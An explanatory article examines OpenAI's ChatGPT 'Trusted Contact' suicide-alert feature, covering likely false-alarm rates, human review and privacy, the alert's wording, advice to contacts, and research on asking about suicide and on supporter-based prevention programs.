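GPT-5.5 Instant was ChatGPT's default model at the time. The gains are large, but OpenAI published no starting rates, so readers can't tell how often the model still fails. If it had responded safely in 40 of 100 suicide conversations before the update, a 50% relative improvement would bring that to 60, but if it had started at 60, the result would be 90. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the figures are relative improvements or percentage points. It deliberately chose difficult cases, so failure rates in everyday use would be different.

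The summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy across more than 4,000 evaluations. OpenAI doesn't say who or what gave the scores. An average of 4.34 could mean that nearly all the summaries contain a small error. On a scale from 1 to 5, it could also mean that five in six are perfect and the sixth is badly wrong, which would be much worse for the people concerned. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the summaries.

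OpenAI says that safety summaries affect ChatGPT's replies, such as by helping it calm a situation down or refuse to give dangerous details, but does not say that the alerts use them. In September, NPR mentioned ChatGPT's training to spot warning signs over time and then its alerts to contacts, which could give the impression that they are a single system. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) quotes more of the company's email, in which spokesperson Gaby Raila connected those signs with how ChatGPT responds: it refuses harmful requests, encourages people to contact someone they trust and points them to crisis services.

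Using the summaries for alerts would make sense, because there is little reason to flag Thursday's chat about the dog on its own. But if a summary wrongly recorded that a user had made plans to die, the error could affect how software and reviewers assessed her next conversation. OpenAI doesn't say whether users can read or correct their own summaries.

### Earlier results from October 2025

The results OpenAI published in October 2025 are also mostly about replies. In an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in 91% of cases, up from 77% for the previous version. The company also estimated that replies falling short of its standards had become 65% less common in real use. Neither result shows how many people in danger the software would detect. On that subject, OpenAI wrote only that detecting such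 conversations remained "an ongoing area of research."

The 71% to 77% agreement rate among clinicians is for their judgments of ChatGPT's replies. They weren't judging whether the user was likely to attempt suicide, so the figure can't be used as an accuracy rate for Trusted Contact's reviewers.

It still gives a reason for caution. Agreement of around 75% is well above the 50% expected from two people tossing coins, but it is still well short of consensus. If trained clinicians often disagree about whether a reply is good, reviewers will probably disagree sometimes about whether a conversation justifies an alert. OpenAI doesn't say whether a second person checks the decision.

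### A worked example of false alarms

Suppose 100,000 enrolled users chat with ChatGPT in a given week and 150 of them are at serious risk, which matches OpenAI's 0.15% estimate. The software flags 90% of the people at risk, so it finds 135 and misses 15.

How useful those flags are depends mostly on how many of the other 99,850 people the software wrongly flags. Wrongly flagging 0.1% of them produces about 100 false alarms, but wrongly flagging 1% produces about 1,000, which leaves reviewers with more than seven false alarms for every person in danger.

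Suppose human reviewers then approve 90% of the flags about people at risk and dismiss 90% of the false alarms. All these rates are invented, since OpenAI has published none.

| | Software wrongly flags 0.1% | Software wrongly flags 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Flags about people at risk | 135 | 135 |
| False alarms before review | about 100 | about 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 57% | 12% |
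| Alerts about people at risk | about 122 | about 122 |
| False alarms after review | about 10 | about 100 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 92% | 55% |

At the 1% rate, OpenAI would send about 1,000 mistaken messages to relatives and friends if nobody reviewed them first. Many of these people would be frightened, and after two or three mistakes they might stop taking the alerts seriously. Review would stop most of these messages, but almost half of the remaining alerts would still be mistaken, so even careful reviewers can't fully make up for a detector that flags too many people.

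Reviewers can also wrongly dismiss flags for people who really are at risk. In the example, they dismiss 13 or 14 of the 135 correct flags. The software also missed 15 people, whose conversations reviewers never see. In total, no alert is sent for nearly 30 of the 150 people at risk.

If each conversation takes 15 minutes to review, the team would have about 59 hours of reading a week at the lower rate of false alarms and about 283 at the higher rate. With too few people, the team would have to read faster or miss the one-hour target. OpenAI could shorten the queue by raising the threshold for a flag, but it would probably identify fewer people in danger.

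### Why 0.15% is not a true base rate

The base rate here is the share of enrolled users who are at serious risk. OpenAI's estimate covers all weekly users, not just enrolled ones, and is based on what they typed, so it can miss people who are in danger but don't mention it.

The measurement also produces false alarms. Suppose that only 50 people in 100,000 were really at risk, and that OpenAI's method caught 45 of them while wrongly counting 0.1% of everybody else. It would count about 145 people, or close to 0.15%, but more than two thirds of them would not be at risk. OpenAI may have corrected for errors like this, but it doesn't say so.

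Enrolled users may also be at higher risk than other users, because people who know that they go through suicidal periods have the most reason to name a contact. If 1% of enrolled users were at serious risk, the same software with a 1% false alarm rate would produce 900 correct flags and 990 false ones, so nearly half of all flags would be correct. But enrolled users could instead be at lower risk, if the people in most danger don't enroll because they don't want anybody to know.

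### What a reviewer can get wrong

Reviewers see more than a single flagged message, but they still see only text. Altman wrote that ChatGPT shouldn't give suicide instructions but should help an adult who wants to write a fictional story depicting a suicide. A novelist may therefore be using ChatGPT as OpenAI intends when the software flags her. A reviewer who sees chapter headings will probably recognize the text as fiction, but it is much harder to judge if the novelist is depressed and her main character closely resembles her.

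The reviewer also can't be sure who typed the message. When OpenAI disclosed its review of threats to others in August 2025, Futurism asked how the company would stop people from impersonating someone and making violent threats to get the police sent to that person's home. A milder version could happen with Trusted Contact if a roommate picked up an unlocked phone, typed something alarming as a joke and caused an alert to the owner's father. The user warning would help if the owner saw it in time, but OpenAI doesn't describe a button for reporting a mistake.

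Long chat histories are also hard to review. Laura Reiley's daughter Sophie Rottenberg confided in ChatGPT for months before her death in 2025. Reiley later gave NPR the record of those conversations, which is nearly 1,800 pages long. A reviewer could not read that much in an hour and would have to rely on an extract, so whoever or whatever chose the extract would influence the decision. OpenAI does not say how much of a user's history the Trusted Contact reviewers can open.

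OpenAI does not describe its reviewers as talking to the user, whereas a mental health professional who is worried about a patient can ask questions. The reviewers judge the user's conversation with ChatGPT, and the user's state may have changed by the time they finish reading it. OpenAI acknowledges that an alert may not always reflect exactly what someone is going through.

The written standard for sending an alert is also fairly low. Reviewers need only conclude that the conversation "may indicate" a serious concern, not that the user is in danger. That seems sensible, since someone could die if a crisis is missed, while a mistaken alert usually leads to an awkward phone call. But a mistaken alert could do far more harm if the contact reacts with anger or tells the rest of the family, and a reviewer has no obvious way of knowing how a particular contact will behave.

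### Staff reading private conversations

Altman wrote that an AI account may be one of the most personally sensitive accounts a person has, and that conversations with AI deserve the same protection as talks with a doctor or lawyer. He said OpenAI was developing security features to keep data private "even from OpenAI employees." Human review of a suicidal user's chat is an exception to that goal, and it can expose some of the most private things people type.

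A patient knows that the doctor is listening, whereas many people tell ChatGPT things because no person is there. With Trusted Contact, a stranger may read what they wrote, even if the software flagged it by mistake. In the example above, that could happen each week to about 1,000 people who were never in danger. Their conversations may also include details about a boyfriend, a boss or a sick parent who never agreed to share them.

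In response, Altman argued that protections such as medical and legal privilege also have exceptions, and that threats to life should be one of them. In April 2026, OpenAI added that the reviewers who enforce its rules, mainly on violence, have limited access to user information, work within secure systems and must follow confidentiality and data protection requirements. The same safeguards presumably apply to Trusted Contact, though OpenAI has not said so specifically.

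Consent is the better answer to the objection. Enrollment is optional, the help page explains that trained people may read a flagged conversation, and users get a warning before that happens. The strength of this answer depends on whether users understand the review process when they sign up. OpenAI requires them to tick a consent box, but its instructions don't include the box's wording. An adult who ticks a box that clearly mentions human readers has made a real choice. But if the box mentions only sharing the contact's details, many users may not learn about the reviewers until the warning appears, when they are least able to think it over.

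If more software replaced the reviewers, no person would have to read users' conversations. Futurism asked in 2025 whether relying on human moderators to judge tone undercuts the idea of an AI that can solve complex problems. A second model could check the first one's flags, and it would remove some false alarms if the two made different mistakes. But if both misread the same novelist, her sister would get an alert that no person had reviewed. For a message this serious, a human check seems worth the loss of privacy, as long as the user knew about the check when enrolling.

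Limits on staff access don't fully protect the data from others. Under a policy in effect since 1 January 2026, OpenAI (2025) discloses user data to governments that present valid legal process. It may also do so in an emergency if it sincerely believes that someone could die or be badly hurt. The policy refers to danger "to a person," which is broad enough to include the user. It covers government requests and doesn't commit OpenAI to calling the police itself. Still, a record that reviewers once considered someone suicidal could hurt their custody case, and OpenAI doesn't say how long it keeps such records.

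### What OpenAI has not disclosed

Several facts that would help people judge this process are missing from what OpenAI has published:

- **Thresholds.** OpenAI doesn't say how strong the signs must be before the software flags a conversation, or what would persuade a reviewer to send an alert. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was adjusting the thresholds for blocking harmful replies. It could adjust the thresholds for alerts in the same way without users noticing.
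- **Error rates.** The company could easily count how many flags its reviewers dismiss. It would be harder to find out how many people in danger the software misses, since that would mean checking a sample of conversations it did not flag, and so reading more private chats.
- **The number of reviewers.** OpenAI says only that the team is small. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up. One member, Sarah, used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living. That group may or may not handle Trusted Contact. OpenAI has also given no number of enrolled users, so outsiders can't estimate the team's workload.
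- **Qualifications.** "Specially trained" could describe a psychiatric nurse or a content moderator who has taken a short course. OpenAI developed the feature with guidance from clinicians, including a network of more than 260 physicians, but it doesn't say that clinicians read the flagged conversations. The feature is available in most countries, and OpenAI doesn't say which languages the reviewers can read.

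The reviewers' qualifications matter because of what they have to decide. Holly Wilcox, the suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins, told NPR, speaking about chatbots in general, that a person who intends to die by suicide needs to reach a human who is trained in assessing suicide risk and can get them into care. A Trusted Contact reviewer may have that training, but the step OpenAI gives them is to notify a friend or relative, who probably lacks it.

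## What the alert says and what the contact is asked to do

If the reviewers approve an alert, the contact receives a message of about 140 words. OpenAI publishes a sample on its main help page. Suppose the enrolled user is Maya and her contact is her brother Dan.

The message opens with Maya's name. OpenAI tells Dan that it recently detected a conversation in which she discussed suicide in a way that "may indicate a serious safety concern." OpenAI uses "may" only for how serious the conversation was and states as fact that Maya discussed suicide, although further down the page it writes that the user "may have" done so. The softer wording would be more accurate, since someone else could have been using her phone.

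OpenAI then tells Dan that it is alerting him because he is Maya's trusted contact, so that he can reach out to her. It adds that small actions, such as showing that he cares or helping her find more support, can make a difference, and it links to tips for the conversation. The alert itself only asks him to get in touch, so he has to open the link to get the most important advice, which is to ask Maya directly about suicide if he is worried.

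OpenAI then tells Dan that he isn't responsible for keeping Maya safe, doesn't have to act as a counselor or crisis responder, and is part of "a broader support network." This could reassure a frightened brother, or stop him from blaming himself if he was asleep when the message came. But each account has only one contact, so OpenAI has alerted nobody else, and Maya may have no wider network. Dan could reasonably feel more responsible than OpenAI says he is.

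The message ends by cautioning that OpenAI's systems may misread a conversation and that the alert may not match what Maya is feeling at that moment. If Dan is worried about her immediate safety, he should call emergency services or a crisis helpline.

The sample doesn't mention that a trained person read the conversation first. Dan could have learned this from the help pages, but he may have accepted the role months ago, and "our systems" sounds like software working alone. If he thinks the software made a mistake, he may put off calling. OpenAI could prevent that by adding a sentence about the human review. Tom's Guide quoted the same opening lines in May 2026, so OpenAI seems to have kept at least those lines since launch.

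### Email, text, WhatsApp or the app

The alert can reach Dan through the same channels as the invitation, which are email, text, WhatsApp or a notification in the app. As with the invitation, the available channels depend on the details Maya entered and whether Dan has a ChatGPT account. OpenAI lists WhatsApp on its current help page but did not list it in its launch post.

OpenAI doesn't say whether it sends the alert through every available channel at once or picks one. It also doesn't describe phoning the contact, sending a reminder if nobody opens the alert, or giving the contact a way to report back. If Maya entered only an email address and Dan has no account, he may not see an alert sent at 11 p.m. until breakfast.

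Texts are faster but less private. The first sentence of the sample contains both Maya's name and the word "suicide," so a colleague at the next desk could see both in a preview on Dan's locked phone. OpenAI doesn't say whether it words the preview differently.

### What OpenAI leaves out

OpenAI promises not to share chat details or transcripts, so the alert cannot quote the chat. The sample also omits several other things Dan might want to know. The second and third columns below are inferences, since OpenAI explains its choices only in general terms.

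| Missing from the sample | What it could reveal about Maya | How it could help Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript or quotations | Anything she typed, including about him | He would know what is troubling her |
| Time of the conversation, beyond "recently" | Very little | He could tell whether ten minutes or ten hours have passed |
| A grade of urgency | How worried the reviewers were | He could decide whether to leave work now |
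| Her location | Where she is | He could send help to the right place |
| Whether she saw the user warning | Very little | He would know that she may be expecting his call |

OpenAI says it keeps the alert short to protect Maya's privacy. She may have told ChatGPT about her marriage, her debts or her anger at Dan, and he doesn't need to know any of that to ask how she is. A transcript could also start an argument about what she wrote when she needs him to listen. Sharing one is riskiest if the contact is contributing to the user's distress. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), a study of how child safety experts evaluate chatbots, mentions Trusted Contact by name and warns that a guardian who monitors a user could violate their privacy or be the one harming them. The study is about young people, but the warning also applies to an adult whose contact is a controlling partner.

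A short alert may also make people more willing to enroll, though this is untested. NDTV noted at launch that some users may see even an alert without chat logs as a breach of privacy. Psychologist Jennifer Lockman told NPR that people who have never opened up about suicidal thoughts may be more reluctant to sign up when a chatbot suggests it. They would presumably be even less willing if their contact could read the chat.

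The drawback is that Dan can't judge how fast to act. He might get the alert at 2 p.m., in a meeting, 40 minutes from Maya's apartment. He can't tell from the wording whether she wrote that she sometimes wishes she weren't here or that she intends to die tonight. If he treats every alert as an emergency, he may send the police when she wanted a phone call, but if he waits until after work, he may be too late to help her.

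Research on alerts about teenagers shows a similar disagreement. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) showed eight parents and 13 experts in developmental psychology real conversations between young people and chatbot characters. The parents wanted notifications with context, summaries of risky exchanges and advice on how to follow up. The experts preferred to involve other people only in a crisis. Parents also tended to see high risk as soon as suicide or self-harm came up, whereas experts considered how often it came up and for how long.

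That difference can support either side. If Dan reads a transcript the way the parents in the study did, it might frighten him more than it informs him, and a trained reviewer is better placed to judge it. But the alert he gets mentions suicide, the kind of fact that parents found alarming, without the reviewer's view of how worrying the mention was. The study was small and its participants were discussing minors and young adults, so it can't settle what an adult's brother should see.

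OpenAI could add some of the missing information without sharing the chat. The time of the conversation would be the easiest to add, and parents could ask the company for it when parent alerts launched. An urgency rating is harder to justify because a reviewer who has seen only text might rate a case too low, and Dan might then finish his meeting when he should have left. But asking him to call as soon as possible would give him more information than the sample alert does, without requiring OpenAI to rate each case.

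### Whether the user knows that an alert has gone out

ChatGPT warns Maya that an alert is possible, but OpenAI doesn't describe a second message confirming that it has sent the alert. She may find out only when Dan calls.

A second message could let Maya know to expect Dan's call, but it could also alarm her or prompt her to turn off her phone. OpenAI doesn't discuss this choice. Without that message, Dan can't assume Maya knows that OpenAI has contacted him, and she can't tell whether his call is a coincidence.

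### How OpenAI suggests handling the conversation

The advice for contacts is on a separate help page. Like the advice for users, it draws on outside experts, and OpenAI tells contacts that they don't need perfect words. For Dan, the steps would be:

1. Find a private moment and open gently. He could say that he has been thinking about Maya and ask whether she has time to talk.
2. Listen. He should let her set the pace, ask open questions, such as what has been hardest lately, and hold back from solving her problems.
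3. Ask plainly about suicide or self-harm if he is worried. The sample questions include whether she has thought about hurting herself and whether she is having thoughts about ending her life.
4. If she says yes, stay with her and thank her for telling him. He can then ask whether she is thinking of hurting herself today or soon, and what would help her feel safe now.
5. Avoid judging her, playing down her feelings or making her feel guilty. Telling her that things aren't so bad, or how much her death would hurt him, could make the conversation harder.
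6. Offer to help her contact a helpline, a mental health professional or another person she trusts. He can stay with her while she calls or texts.
7. Agree on the next check-in, for example later that day or tomorrow.

OpenAI tells contacts that they can keep the conversation general at first, and none of its sample openings mentions the alert. In one, the contact says that the person hasn't seemed like themselves lately. That would be untrue if Dan hasn't spoken to Maya for a month, and she may guess why he is calling because of the warning. Starting with "how are you?" is reasonable, but if she asks whether ChatGPT contacted him, he should tell her, because she chose him thinking she could trust him.

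When Maya asks Dan to take the role, she could make this easier by telling him whether she would want him to mention an alert straight away.

### If the person won't talk or doesn't answer

Maya might answer the phone and say she doesn't want to discuss it. If Dan believes she can stay safe for now, OpenAI advises him to respect her wish and tell her he is still available. He can also ask whether she would find it easier to talk to someone else.

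If she doesn't answer, Dan should try another way of contacting her. He can also ask another trusted person to check on her, such as a neighbor with a key. OpenAI doesn't suggest how long to keep trying before treating silence as an emergency. Someone who misses three calls may be in danger or just away from her phone, and Dan doesn't know when she wrote the message that led to the alert.

OpenAI tells contacts to call emergency services in any of these situations:

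- The person may be in immediate danger.
- They have a plan to harm themselves.
- They cannot stay safe.
- The contact does not feel safe.

Dan would usually have to ask Maya directly whether she has a plan. OpenAI's sample questions cover whether she might act today or soon, but none explicitly mentions a plan, so he would have to think of that question himself.

OpenAI tells contacts to call "local" emergency services, but if Dan lives in Madrid and Maya lives in Toronto, his emergency number may not connect him to responders near her. The alert also doesn't include her address. Although OpenAI doesn't suggest it, they could write down her address, the number for emergency services where she lives and the name of someone nearby before he accepts the role.

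### Does asking about suicide make it more likely?

Step 3 is probably the hardest. To reassure contacts, OpenAI tells them that, according to research, asking people if they are suicidal doesn't increase suicidal thoughts or behaviors. Many people, including some health professionals, fear that it does. Several of the cancer-care staff interviewed for *Practitioners' perspective* (2025) worried that asking could give a patient the idea. One of them had rejected that belief on a questionnaire but then expressed it in the interview.

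Dan has less reason for this fear than most people. If the alert is right, Maya has already raised the subject herself, so he wouldn't be introducing it. The research matters more if the alert is a false alarm, or if he worries that talking about suicidal thoughts will make them stronger.

Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues (2022) reviewed 17 studies of whether asking people about suicide or self-harm causes harm. They pooled eight that compared people who had answered such questions with people who hadn't, and found no statistically significant effect on suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts, self-harm without suicidal intent, or distress. The strongest evidence came from eight trials that randomly assigned who got the questions. Those trials had a low or unclear risk of bias, while the other studies were of low to moderate quality.

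The review therefore supports OpenAI's advice, but more cautiously than OpenAI's wording suggests. Polihronis and colleagues found no harm but wanted more high-quality trials before drawing a firm conclusion. Suicide attempts are also rare enough that a few studies could miss a small increase.

*On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality*, a 2018 review, pooled 13 articles and found no significant harm from assessment. ("Iatrogenic" means caused by the care itself.) *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide*, a review by Blades and colleagues from the same year, combined 18 studies and found slight improvements. Suicidal thoughts fell by about an eighth of a standard deviation, a small change, and the odds of suicidal behavior were about 29% lower. The fall in suicidal thoughts was nearly twice as large among adolescents as among adults.

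Those improvements don't show that a question from Dan would make Maya feel better. Blades and colleagues measured how much people's suicidal thoughts fell between the start and end of a study. If people join a study during a bad period, many will improve anyway. The review also covered exposure to suicide-related material other than questions.

*Asking About Suicide Doesn't Trigger Suicidal Ideation* (Shaughnessy, 2012) summarizes a 2011 primary care trial in which some patients with depression answered six questions about suicide. The questions did not increase their thoughts that life is not worth living. One weakness is that the trial didn't conceal the allocation, so staff could have known which group the next patient would join. *Tips from Other Journals* (Wellbery) describes a 2005 trial of suicide screening among students, in which researchers concluded that fears of added distress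 or suicidal behavior were misplaced.

Newer studies have asked the same people about suicide many times. *Asking preadolescents about suicide* (2026) followed 194 children aged 8 to 12 for a year, some with earlier suicidal thoughts or behavior and some without. Repeated screening was not associated with harm in either group (The Mental Elf, *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts*). In *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts* (2024), patients repeatedly answered phone surveys for 28 days. The surveys did not make their suicidal thoughts worse overall, though a few people gave negative feedback.

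An average can hide people who react badly. *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments* (2026) reports interviews with people at particularly high risk who had answered repeated surveys in daily life. Some said a survey had intensified or even triggered their suicidal thoughts. The effect faded within a few hours, and nobody reported that it had influenced their plans or behavior. Those participants had been told to stop if the surveys became too much, which may have protected them. Dan could do something similar by letting Maya pause the conversation and checking in again that evening.

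All these studies tested questions from researchers, clinicians or screening forms. None tested a question prompted by a company's alert, and a worried brother may sound panicked or angry. The evidence is still good enough for Dan to ask, because staying silent is also risky when people often don't mention suicidal thoughts unless someone asks. But it doesn't show that every way of asking is safe.

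### How to phrase the question

The wording of a question about self-harm can affect whether the person answers honestly. *Asking about self-harm during risk assessment in psychosocial assessments* (2023) examined how emergency department staff questioned patients. More than half of the questions invited a "no," as in "you're not thinking of hurting yourself, are you?" Patients disclosed self-harm in 8% of cases after these questions, compared with 65% after questions that invited a "yes."

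The wording probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because staff may have invited a "yes" mainly when a patient already seemed to be in danger. Still, a person who can tell that the hoped-for answer is "no" can easily give it to avoid talking about suicide, and about a third of the patients who said no seemed disengaged or unconvinced. OpenAI's sample questions, such as "Are you having thoughts about ending your life?", don't hint at the answer Dan wants. If Maya says no in a flat voice and changes the subject, he shouldn't treat that as proof that she is safe.

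The same study found that patients struggled when staff asked them to predict whether they would harm themselves. OpenAI's question about what could help the person feel safe right now is easier to answer because it is about the present.

Contacts may know what to ask and still not ask it. *Effects of gatekeeper trainings from the Austrian national suicide prevention program* (2023) followed people who had taken a course on recognizing suicide risk and helping. Afterwards they asked about suicide slightly more often when they saw warning signs. They also asked depressed people more often, but that increase was too small to be statistically significant. The alert gives a contact a clearer prompt than those trainees had, because it names one person and gives a reason to worry. But the trainees had taken a course, while Dan may have only a help page that he first opens after the alert arrives.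 Reading it when he accepts the invitation would give him time to practice asking about suicide.

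## Whether reaching a chosen person can prevent suicide

Even a contact who knows exactly what to ask can prevent a suicide attempt only if hearing from them makes the user safer. OpenAI expects that it will because, as it wrote at launch, expert guidance counts social connection among the most important protections against suicide. Its reasoning combines three claims that need different evidence:

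- People with stronger social ties are less likely to die by suicide.
- People at risk do better if they name supporters in advance.
- A message from a company to one of those supporters makes a suicide attempt less likely.

Long-running studies support the link between social ties and suicide. Researchers have tested programs in which people name supporters in advance, but those programs included other help, such as phone calls from a clinician. OpenAI has published no test of whether its alerts prevent suicide attempts, so the best available evidence comes from programs that only partly resemble Trusted Contact.

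### Social ties and suicide risk

In *Social Integration and Suicide Mortality Among Men* (2014), Tsai, Lucas and colleagues followed nearly 35,000 American men for 24 years, and 147 of the men died by suicide. The researchers scored each man on whether he was married, his contact with friends and relatives, and his participation in religious and other groups. After they adjusted for other differences between the men, the suicide rate was about 60% lower among the best-connected than among the most isolated.

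This doesn't prove that the social ties protected the men. Someone who is becoming depressed may stop seeing his friends, so isolation can be a result of the illness as well as a cause of suicide risk. The researchers also measured lasting ties, such as a marriage, rather than a single phone call. A woman who names her sister as her contact doesn't gain a new relationship. At most, Trusted Contact gets her sister to call when it matters.

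### Safety plans with follow-up calls

A safety plan is a list of coping steps and people to call in a crisis, written with a clinician. As with Trusted Contact, people choose their supporters before they need them, but with a safety plan, the person in crisis has to make the call.

The best-known study is *Comparison of the Safety Planning Intervention With Follow-up vs Usual Care* (2018), by Stanley, Brown and colleagues. They studied 1,640 patients who came to the emergency departments of nine US veterans' hospitals because of suicidal thoughts or behavior. At five hospitals, patients wrote a safety plan with staff, who then phoned them at least twice after they went home. At the other four, patients got usual care. Over the next six months, 3.0% of the patients with safety plans and 5.3% of the others engaged in suicidal behavior. The patients with plans also had about twice the odds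 of attending an outpatient mental health appointment.

*Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* (2025) incorrectly calls this a randomized trial. Patients' treatment depended on which hospital they went to, so other differences between the hospitals could explain part of the result.

Weinstock, Jones and colleagues (2025) did assign people at random in a later study, *Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention*. They recruited 800 people at risk of suicide in two US jails and analyzed the 655 who were released into the community. Everyone got extra monitoring and emergency referrals. About half also wrote a safety plan and were due to get four to eight phone calls from the same clinician over six months.

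The people with safety plans had an average of 1.82 suicide events a year, 42% fewer than the average of 3.11 for the others. These events were suicide attempts, preparations for an attempt, suicide-related hospital stays and suicide deaths. The people with safety plans also had 55% fewer attempts. The trial was too small to show whether safety plans prevented deaths.

In this trial, safety planning seems to have reduced repeated crises more than it prevented a first one. Twelve people with safety plans had ten or more events, compared with 27 in the other group, but about 46% of each group had none.

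Weinstock and colleagues also examined why the program worked and found that a greater feeling of belonging explained only about 5% of the reduction in suicide events, below the 10% they had set as meaningful. This counts somewhat against OpenAI's reasoning, because a program that encourages people to turn to others seems to have worked mostly in some other way. But the researchers could not explain most of the effect with anything they measured. They also measured belonging in general, using a questionnaire, and not whether a friend answered a call during a crisis.

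Reviews suggest that safety plans work best alongside other care. *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* reports that, in pooled studies of adults, safety planning was associated with a 43% lower risk of suicidal behavior. In *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents*, Albaum, Irwin and colleagues (2025) found no such benefit from safety planning alone in young people, but they had only five studies, all with a moderate to high risk of bias. *Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations* (2026) describes better results when clinicians combined safety plans with follow-up calls or coordinated care.

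Trusted Contact lets users choose a supporter in advance, but no clinician calls them afterwards. Users who already have a therapist could get both a chosen supporter and a clinician's follow-up by adding their contact to a safety plan.

### The Youth-Nominated Support Team

In this American program, teenagers leaving a psychiatric hospital chose adults to support them. The trial enrolled 448 teenagers aged 13 to 17 who had recently attempted suicide or had serious suicidal thoughts. About half got only the usual treatment, while the others also named an average of 3.4 caring adults each from their family, school or community.

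The adults got much more than a message. According to CrimeSolutions' *Youth-Nominated Support Team-Version II (YST-II)*, a review on a US Justice Department website, a mental health professional spent about an hour teaching them about:

- the teenager's difficulties and treatment plan
- the warning signs of suicide
- emergency services
- ways of talking with the teenager.

Staff then phoned the adults every week for three months and urged them to be in touch with the teenager weekly.

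The first results showed that after a year the program had made no significant difference to suicidal thoughts, depression or hopelessness. *A Further Look at Therapeutic Interventions for Suicide Attempts and Self-Harm* reports that neither this version of the program nor an earlier one had a significant effect on suicide attempts. CrimeSolutions rated the program "No Effects" in 2014.

Years later, the researchers searched national death records. King, Arango and colleagues reported in *Association of the Youth-Nominated Support Team Intervention for Suicidal Adolescents* (2019) that 13 of the 225 teenagers in the usual-treatment group had died within 11 to 14 years, compared with 2 of the 223 whose chosen adults had been supported. CrimeSolutions reviewed the new results in 2020 and raised its rating of the intervention to "Promising."

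This is the most striking evidence that involving chosen supporters might save lives, but it rests on 15 deaths from all causes, and the difference in recorded suicides alone was not statistically significant. The researchers decided to compare deaths only after the original trial was over. If two of the 13 deaths had occurred in the supported group, the split would have been 11 to 4, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight. King and colleagues called for another trial to check the result.

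Programs of this kind rarely show an effect on deaths. *Mortality in adolescents after therapeutic intervention for self‐harm* (2025) pooled 24 trials with 3,470 adolescents and found no significant effect of therapy on mortality.

If the program saved lives, it may have done so by keeping teenagers in treatment, which the staff had asked the adults to encourage. Teenagers with supported adults attended an average of 26.2 outpatient therapy sessions in the first year, compared with 22.5 for the others. They were also about twice as likely to get outpatient treatment for drug or alcohol problems (12.1% compared with 6.0%). A trusted contact doesn't get the user's treatment plan and may not know whether there is one.

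### Daily texts to parents

The closest thing to a test of messaging a supporter is a small trial reported in *Building toward a text-based intervention for parents of suicidal adolescents* (Czyz, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 120 parents whose teenagers had come to an emergency department at risk of suicide. For six weeks, some parents got daily texts encouraging them to take recommended steps to keep their child safe. Some of these parents also got texts about looking after themselves, but the additional texts made no clear difference.

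Parents who got the texts took more steps to prevent suicide, and over 12 weeks their children attempted suicide at a rate 77% lower than in the comparison group. However, the plausible range was from 4% to 94% lower. The researchers described the analysis as exploratory and want a larger trial before anyone relies on the result.

The result is still encouraging for Trusted Contact because it suggests that automated messages can change what a supporter does. But these parents already knew their child was in danger and got a text every day for six weeks. A user's college friend may get a single alert about someone he believed was fine.

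Even relatives who know about the danger find it hard to help. *Health System Stakeholder Perspectives on a Text-Based Intervention for Caregivers* (2026) reports that many caregivers feel stressed, overwhelmed and unsure how to support a young person after an emergency visit. A contact who has had no time to prepare will probably find it at least as hard.

Another approach is to alert a professional. Weinstock and colleagues describe a project, still under evaluation, that notifies community clinicians when one of their clients leaves jail so that the clinicians can check in. The process is similar to Trusted Contact's, but the alert goes to someone who is trained and may already be treating the client.

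### Brief caring messages

Researchers have also sent short, supportive messages, called caring contacts, directly to people at risk. In the original trial, Motto and Bostrom randomly assigned more than 800 patients who had been in hospital for depression or suicide risk and had refused further treatment to get either a series of these messages or none. The patients who got the messages had a significantly lower suicide rate over the first two years, according to the 2022 editorial *Brief interventions in suicide prevention across the continuum of care*.

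The evidence from later trials is less clear. The editorial cites a review that added five studies and found no overall reduction in suicide. At two years, two of the studies showed a lower risk and one showed a higher risk. The editorial suggests that if caring messages do prevent suicide, they probably work best for people like those in the original trial, who had turned down other care.

*Effect of Augmenting Standard Care for Military Personnel* (2019) describes a trial in which researchers texted 11 caring messages over a year to soldiers and Marines who had suicidal thoughts. The texts had no significant effect on the two main outcomes, which were current suicidal thoughts and hospitalization or medical evacuation because of suicide risk. Suicide attempts were less common among people who got the texts (9.0%) than among those who did not (14.9%), but this was a secondary outcome, and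 the researchers had follow-up data on attempts for only about 70% of participants.

The largest recent review, *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* (Homan, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026), includes 36 trials with more than 9,000 adults who had already attempted suicide. It covers a wider group of programs, including short courses of therapy, phone calls and postcards. In the 23 trials that measured further attempts, the programs reduced the odds of another attempt by 28%. If 15 in 100 people would otherwise attempt suicide again, about 11 would do so with these programs.

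When Homan and colleagues adjusted for studies that may have gone unpublished, the reduction shrank to 16% and was no longer statistically significant. They considered this adjustment unreliable because the trials differed so much. The programs also reduced suicidal thoughts slightly, but that benefit faded over time.

It is unclear what makes brief contact work when it does. *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization* (2026) names better social support and more knowledge about suicide prevention as the most common explanations. One open question is whether people need to be able to reply. A trial described in AFSP's *Effectiveness of Two-Way Caring Texts vs One-Way Caring Texts vs Usual Care* was designed to enroll 894 people and find out, and the researchers expected texts that allow a reply to work better. (AFSP is the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention.)

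None of these programs does what a Trusted Contact alert does:

| Program | Who gets the messages or calls | How often | Support from professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan with calls | The person at risk | Several calls over weeks or months | A clinician helps write the plan and usually makes the calls |
| Youth-Nominated Support Team | Several chosen adults | Weekly for three months | Staff train and advise the adults |
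| Texts to parents | A parent | Daily for six weeks | The teenager has just been to an emergency department |
| Caring texts | The person at risk | 11 times in a year | The texts add to standard care |
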